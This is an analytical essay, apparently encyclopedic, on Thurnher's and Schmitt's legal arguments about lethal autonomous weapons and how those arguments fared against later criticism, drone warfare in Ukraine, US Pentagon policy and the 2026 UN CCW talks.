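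In 2013, Thurnher included the settings he had recommended to commanders in 2012 in this legal test, under distinction. He wrote that a weapon might need only a low ability to distinguish lawful targets in deserts, underwater, in Korea's demilitarized zone, or in high-intensity war against a declared enemy. In a city or a counterinsurgency, even a weapon with the best sensors might fail. He also listed strict rules of engagement and limits on area and time as ways to help satisfy proportionality. By this reasoning, a commander who ignored limits that Thurnher had treated as matters of prudence in 2012 might be breaking the law.

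Thurnher was also more cautious about how often the law would permit the weapons. He did not repeat his prediction that it would do so in the vast majority of circumstances, and by 2016 he expected their use to be lawful in many circumstances.

In February 2013, Schmitt replied to Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He cited Thurnher's 2012 article in a footnote as one of three works on the weapons' legality, but did not discuss its argument. His main complaint about *Losing Humanity* was that it confused weapons that are unlawful per se with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A rifle, for instance, is lawful, although shooting a civilian with it is not.

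This is a good answer to the claim that existing law already rules out all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to the call for a new treaty, because states can ban a weapon that existing law permits. Schmitt therefore needed a separate argument against a ban, and he argued that nobody yet understood the weapons well enough to justify one.

### The Scud argument and its price

Schmitt and Thurnher's "Out of the Loop" grew partly out of this reply, and both works use Iraq's Scud missiles to explain the distinction. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq launched Scuds toward cities that contained military targets. These attacks were unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit those targets reliably. The missiles were not unlawful per se, because Iraq could have used them against troops in open desert.

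Schmitt and Thurnher concluded from this that even an autonomous weapon "completely incapable" of telling a civilian from a combatant can be lawful where there are no civilians. Their examples were a tank formation in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes.

The comparison is limited because a Scud comes down within minutes near a place that people chose, whereas a robot may search for hours and travel a long way. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore required that such a weapon be confined to an area, either by its range or by its programming. Schmitt had written in February that operators could also limit how long it operates. In the later article, he and Thurnher wrote that the weapon "arguably" must have a time limit, since few places are always empty of civilians.

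Even a desert without civilians may contain people who are not lawful targets, such as medics travelling with a tank formation or crew members who are wounded or trying to surrender. Artillery aimed at the tanks may hit an ambulance by accident, but a robot that cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets might select the ambulance as its target. The argument is strongest for brief attacks on warships or tanks that are still fighting.

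Schmitt and Thurnher also conceded a point to the critics. If a state designs an autonomous anti-personnel weapon for cities where soldiers and civilians mix, the weapon must be able to tell them apart. Otherwise, they wrote, it is indiscriminate per se. Existing law would then prohibit the weapon without a new treaty, however careful a commander's orders were.

How much this concession matters depends on what the designers say the weapon is for. Schmitt and Thurnher explained that lawyers reviewing a new weapon consider its intended use and generally leave aside possible misuse. A machine unable to recognize civilians would fail the review if its maker intended it for cities, but could pass if its maker intended it for the open sea. Sending it into a city later would be unlawful, but the review would not have prevented it. Lawful use would then depend on the geographic limits that Thurnher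 had recommended as a matter of prudence.

Even a weapon that can distinguish civilians from combatants will sometimes produce uncertain identifications. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher took this to mean enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They imagined software that calculates the doubt from sensor data, such as a small body, which would suggest a child, or a missile launch, which would suggest a combatant. Operators would set the level of doubt at which the weapon must hold fire, and could set it higher in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. If displaced civilians then arrived, operators might change the setting remotely, if they still had a working link to the weapon.

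### Precautions and the choice of weapon

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. In 2012, Thurnher mentioned them only in a footnote citing Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty. In 2013, they became central to the legal argument. Schmitt criticized Human Rights Watch for failing to examine them, although the Thurnher article he had cited barely examined them either.

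One precaution is to verify the target. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker would have to use all the weapon's relevant sensors, and perhaps send another drone ahead to locate the enemy. The attacker could omit the extra drone if the risk to it outweighed the improvement in identification, or if it was needed more on other missions. Another is to choose the less harmful of two equally useful targets, such as a power line instead of a substation.

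The most important precaution here is the choice of weapon. Suppose a commander can send either an autonomous drone or a remotely piloted one against a missile launcher near a village, and expects the piloted drone to harm fewer civilians. If the piloted drone is just as likely to succeed and puts its operator at no significant risk, the law forbids sending the autonomous one.

A remote operator is usually far from danger, so the commander needs some other reason to prefer the autonomous drone. The likely reasons come from Thurnher's military case: the enemy is jamming the link, the target will disappear before an operator can react, or no piloted drone is free. These conditions therefore help determine when an autonomous weapon is lawful, as well as when it is useful.

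The rule is weak when alternatives are scarce. Schmitt and Thurnher compared an autonomous weapon only with "other readily available systems". A military that replaced its piloted drones with autonomous ones would have fewer alternatives and therefore more legal freedom to use the autonomous ones.

The rule can also favor autonomy. In a footnote to his January note, Thurnher wrote that the law might sometimes require the use of an autonomous weapon if that was feasible and would protect civilians better. Schmitt and Thurnher used this to argue against a ban, saying that a ban could leave a commander free to use a more harmful weapon because the less harmful one was prohibited. Their argument depends on autonomous weapons sometimes being less harmful, and Schmitt admitted in February 2013 that nobody could yet say whether they would be.

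### Programming, launching and blame

Schmitt began the move from state responsibility toward individual responsibility in February 2013. He reasoned that a human must decide how to program the weapon, and he extended the blame to superiors who should have known of criminal programming and did nothing.

Schmitt and Thurnher repeated the sentence about programming a few months later and added "and when to launch it". The addition was an improvement, because the commander who launches the weapon chooses the place and time, possibly years after the programmer has finished work. They thought a designer would generally not be liable except for building a system specifically to commit war crimes. Both works cited the 2012 directive as evidence that the US government accepted individual responsibility. The directive required those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate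 care and within the law of war.

Schmitt and Thurnher's conclusion that humans are never really "out of the loop" stretches the meaning of the phrase, because by their standard a soldier who lays a mine and walks away is still in the loop.

Their claim that humans will always be accountable is right about a commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will attack civilians. But if a commander reasonably launches a well-tested weapon into an empty desert and it kills a family that nobody could have expected to find there, the commander has probably committed no crime. The relatives could then turn only to the state, as Thurnher had suggested in 2012, and the state would be liable under the law of war only if the attack had broken that law.

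## Citations, criticism and later events, 2012 to 2026

Later writers seem to have used Thurnher's article for its military case as well as its law. Schmitt cited it on legality in 2013. *Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017), a survey of the debate for the US Army journal *Military Review*, apparently quotes Thurnher's sentence on tempo and severed communications links as an argument for the weapons. Quoting it repeats an officer's opinion of what the weapons could do without testing that opinion.

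Amanda Del Re, an Army major at the Naval War College, reached much the same conclusion as Thurnher in a student paper subtitled "Take the Human Out of the Loop". Her main reason was that the weapons would save lives, whereas Thurnher had stressed staffing, speed and communications.

The best-known critics disputed the claim, made by Thurnher, Schmitt, Arkin and others, that machines could choose targets lawfully. Their objections therefore apply to Thurnher's article whether or not the critics had read it.

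### Reading intentions

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* on November 19, 2012. It called for a treaty against developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. On distinction, it argued that telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on understanding the person's intentions. In its example, two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier could recognize a parent's fear and a children's game, while a machine might register only two armed people and a third running toward it.

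A robot under Thurnher's order to hold fire until someone shot at it would spare this family, but it would do a poor job of guarding troops who needed protection before the first shot. The example counts most against using autonomous weapons in counterinsurgency, where Thurnher himself advised against them, and counts little against using them to hunt warships.

On proportionality, *Losing Humanity* argued that programmers could not foresee every situation and that proportionality judgments depend on a commander's common sense and good faith. It also disputed the idea that a lack of emotion is an advantage, since compassion can stop soldiers from killing civilians, and soldiers sometimes refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, whereas a robot would obey.

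Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. Psychological research shows that bias, exhaustion and negative emotions badly distort decisions, especially in danger. Heller concluded that autonomous weapons would eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers do.

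The war in Ukraine has provided evidence for Heller's view of humans. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians around the city of Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. The pilots had live video of the people they were attacking. Still, a commander who wants to kill civilians could also send a robot, which could not refuse the order as a human pilot could.

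Heller's comparison is a good answer to the claim that machines can never meet the legal standard, since the law does not demand perfection from people either. But it doesn't show when machines will meet that standard. A lower average error rate might also hide a new danger. Soldiers make many of their mistakes separately, but a thousand robots running the same software could all mistake the same kind of farm vehicle for a missile launcher.

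### Weapons for empty battlefields

Markus Wagner, a law professor, argued that the usual examples of settings where autonomous weapons could be used lawfully, such as remote deserts and the open sea, are so rare that weapons lawful only there would be close to useless. This objection is harder for Thurnher to answer than the claim that the weapons are always illegal, because his advice to commanders relied on the same kind of setting.

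The strength of Wagner's point depends on which war a military is preparing for. In Afghanistan, it would have ruled out most missions. A navy expecting to fight enemy warships far from shipping lanes would find it much less persuasive. A narrow use can also justify an expensive weapon, since militaries buy torpedoes even though they are no use in a city.

The war in Ukraine complicates both positions. Drones and artillery have made a wide strip along the front so dangerous that most civilians have left, so a land war can come close to Thurnher's preferred setting. But some residents stay, often because they are old or ill, and others return for belongings or animals. A programmer who assumed that anyone moving there was a combatant would be wrong about these civilians, whom the law is meant to protect.

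Wagner's objection also suggests that a government that has bought thousands of autonomous weapons for a naval war may want to use them in its next war, whatever the setting. The legal limits would then have to restrain commanders who already had these weapons and might have few others.

### Blame and the decision to kill

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had described the accountability problem in 2007. If a machine's choices are really its own, he argued, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or commander for them, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He thought this made the weapons unethical, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

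According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the US government holds that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and remains with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve the systems. Schmitt and Thurnher had also held commanders and operators responsible, along with designers who built a weapon to break the law. But if everyone involved acts carefully, there may be nobody to prosecute for an unlawful attack.

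Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, tried to fill this gap in *War Torts* (2016). She proposed that states pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even when nobody has committed a war crime. Her proposal builds on Thurnher's 2012 answer that the state would be responsible, but she acknowledges, as he did not, that existing law gives victims few practical ways to hold the state to account. Payment would help victims' families and might make militaries more careful, but it would not satisfy critics who want a person to stand trial.

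Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a different objection in his April 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He suggested that it might be wrong to give the machines the power of life and death even if they could comply with the law, because a human being ought to consider each decision to kill. He asked states to suspend work on the weapons until they had agreed on rules.

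Heyns's objection doesn't depend on accuracy, so better sensors wouldn't resolve it. Heller replies that many human combatants never give a victim the consideration Heyns had in mind. An artillery crew, for example, may fire at map coordinates without seeing anyone. That makes it difficult to condemn autonomous weapons on this ground without also condemning much of ordinary warfare.

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz accept that humans have often killed without restraint, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that autonomous weapons would make killing more systematic by reducing people to objects that match a target profile and weakening their operators' moral restraint. On this view, the example of the artillery crew is a reason to worry about autonomous weapons rather than a precedent for accepting them. The argument is strongest for weapons that target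 people, and it is hard to see how it applies to a Phalanx shooting at a missile.

### Jamming, drones and the human role

The Google car project that Thurnher cited became Waymo. According to the company's analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), its driverless cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But people on California roads don't normally try to jam or deceive the cars, so Ukraine has been a much better test of what Thurnher wrote about communications.

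Thurnher was right that radio links would be a weak point. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and linked the losses to Russian electronic warfare. Small attack drones are most vulnerable near the end of a flight, when they drop low toward the target and hills or buildings weaken the signal.

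One answer was software that completes the attack. A pilot flies the drone by video and marks a vehicle on the screen. The software follows the vehicle in the camera image and steers the drone toward it, even if the video link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this autonomous guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Because the pilot still chooses the target, the 2012 directive would have called such a drone semi-autonomous.

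The other answer to jamming was to control drones by cable. From 2024, Russian and Ukrainian forces used growing numbers of drones that unwind a thin optical fiber as they fly. Jamming doesn't affect the fiber, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. Thurnher had treated the link to a human operator as a weakness that autonomy would fix. Fiber protects that link from jamming without autonomy, but only within the length of the cable.

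| Answer to jamming | Who picks the target | When a person can last call off the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that follows a marked target | The pilot, from live video | When the link fails | It may lose the target or follow the wrong object |
| Fiber-optic cable | The pilot, from live video | Just before impact | The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag |
| Drone that searches alone, such as the Harpy | The machine, within a set area and type of target | At launch, or when any link fails | Nobody checks what it has found |

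There is less evidence for weapons in the bottom row. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which closely matches Thurnher's forecast. But it did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in that attack, or that they had killed anyone.

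Early in the war in Ukraine, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones both had some autonomous capability, but Heller found it unclear whether either side had used them fully autonomously, because a human normally supervised their missions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that by November 2026 campaigners were saying armies had already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. Outsiders can rarely verify such claims, because the same drone may attack with or without a pilot choosing the target, and the wreckage looks the same either way.

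Thurnher's forecast about numbers also needs qualifying. Ukraine said it had produced more than two million drones in 2024, far more than the 7,000 American drones that had impressed him, yet it still relied heavily on pilots who flew attack drones one at a time. The staffing burden he described was real, but cheap drones and quickly trained pilots let an army bear it for longer than he expected. Those pilots are now targets, which gives an army another reason to automate the pilots' work.

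### American policy

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, remained the center of US policy after 2012. As of March 2026, its latest version dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive does not cover mines, although Thurnher had compared a faulty lethal autonomous robot (LAR) to one. It also excludes unarmed aircraft such as the Global Hawk, however autonomous they are.

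The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that, under the directive, a commander can exercise human judgment without controlling each attack by hand. Anthropic, an AI company, had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. The mistaken belief that the Pentagon requires a human in the loop persisted after the directive's 2023 update. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders often repeated it.

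The United States was slow to use the freedom that the directive gave it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that a Pentagon spokesperson had reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review that most LARs would need. Seven years after Thurnher's article, then, LARs had not reached even the approval stage, despite legal permission and a military argument for them. Human Rights Watch was more worried about the future, because the 2023 directive kept the waiver for urgent military need.

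On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed schedule for revising the directive, meant to keep it up to date with advances in AI.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk. He said the 2023 procedures ensured that weapons worked as intended, stayed within geographic limits and could be stopped. Thurnher had urged commanders to adopt similar restrictions. Gallego asked what would protect troops if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

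At the same time, Congress was considering putting the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgment into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defense bill with that provision on June 10, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder to change, because a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite a directive but needs Congress to amend a law. But the bill would leave the standard as vague as it is in the directive.

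Analysts also disagreed about what the directive should regulate. CSIS proposed treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favored a more modest update. The difference matters for Thurnher's definition of a LAR, which is based on a single robot that finds and attacks its target. Software at a headquarters might instead compare images from many sensors and send a drone a list of coordinates, which an officer approves after a glance. The drone would not be a LAR because it chooses nothing, even though software did most of the target selection.

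On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027, as the date for the command's first operations. The command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not come.

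The command's stated mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". That includes drones with a pilot choosing every target, so the mission is not specifically the commitment to autonomy that Thurnher had asked for, though it looks similar. The memo also told the armed services to create robotics career fields, so the Pentagon evidently expects its drones to need many specialists. The Pentagon's case for drones relies heavily on cost, as part of Thurnher's case for autonomous weapons did. It expects to save money by destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones, whereas he expected to save on operators.

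### The UN talks

States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty framework they had used to ban blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

Supporters of a treaty hoped for a breakthrough at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Political support was broad, and Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted on October 29 for a UN resolution on the weapons.

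The conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Stanciuc, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

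At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, negotiators announced a compromise under which a group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026).

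The legal disagreement resembled the one Thurnher had entered in 2012. Russia maintained that the law of armed conflict already governed autonomous weapons. Most of the participating governments replied that this law was not designed for automated decisions about targets. By the count of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count is better evidence of the opponents' diplomatic isolation than of what a treaty would achieve, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the governments resisting this one include several of the leading makers of military drones.
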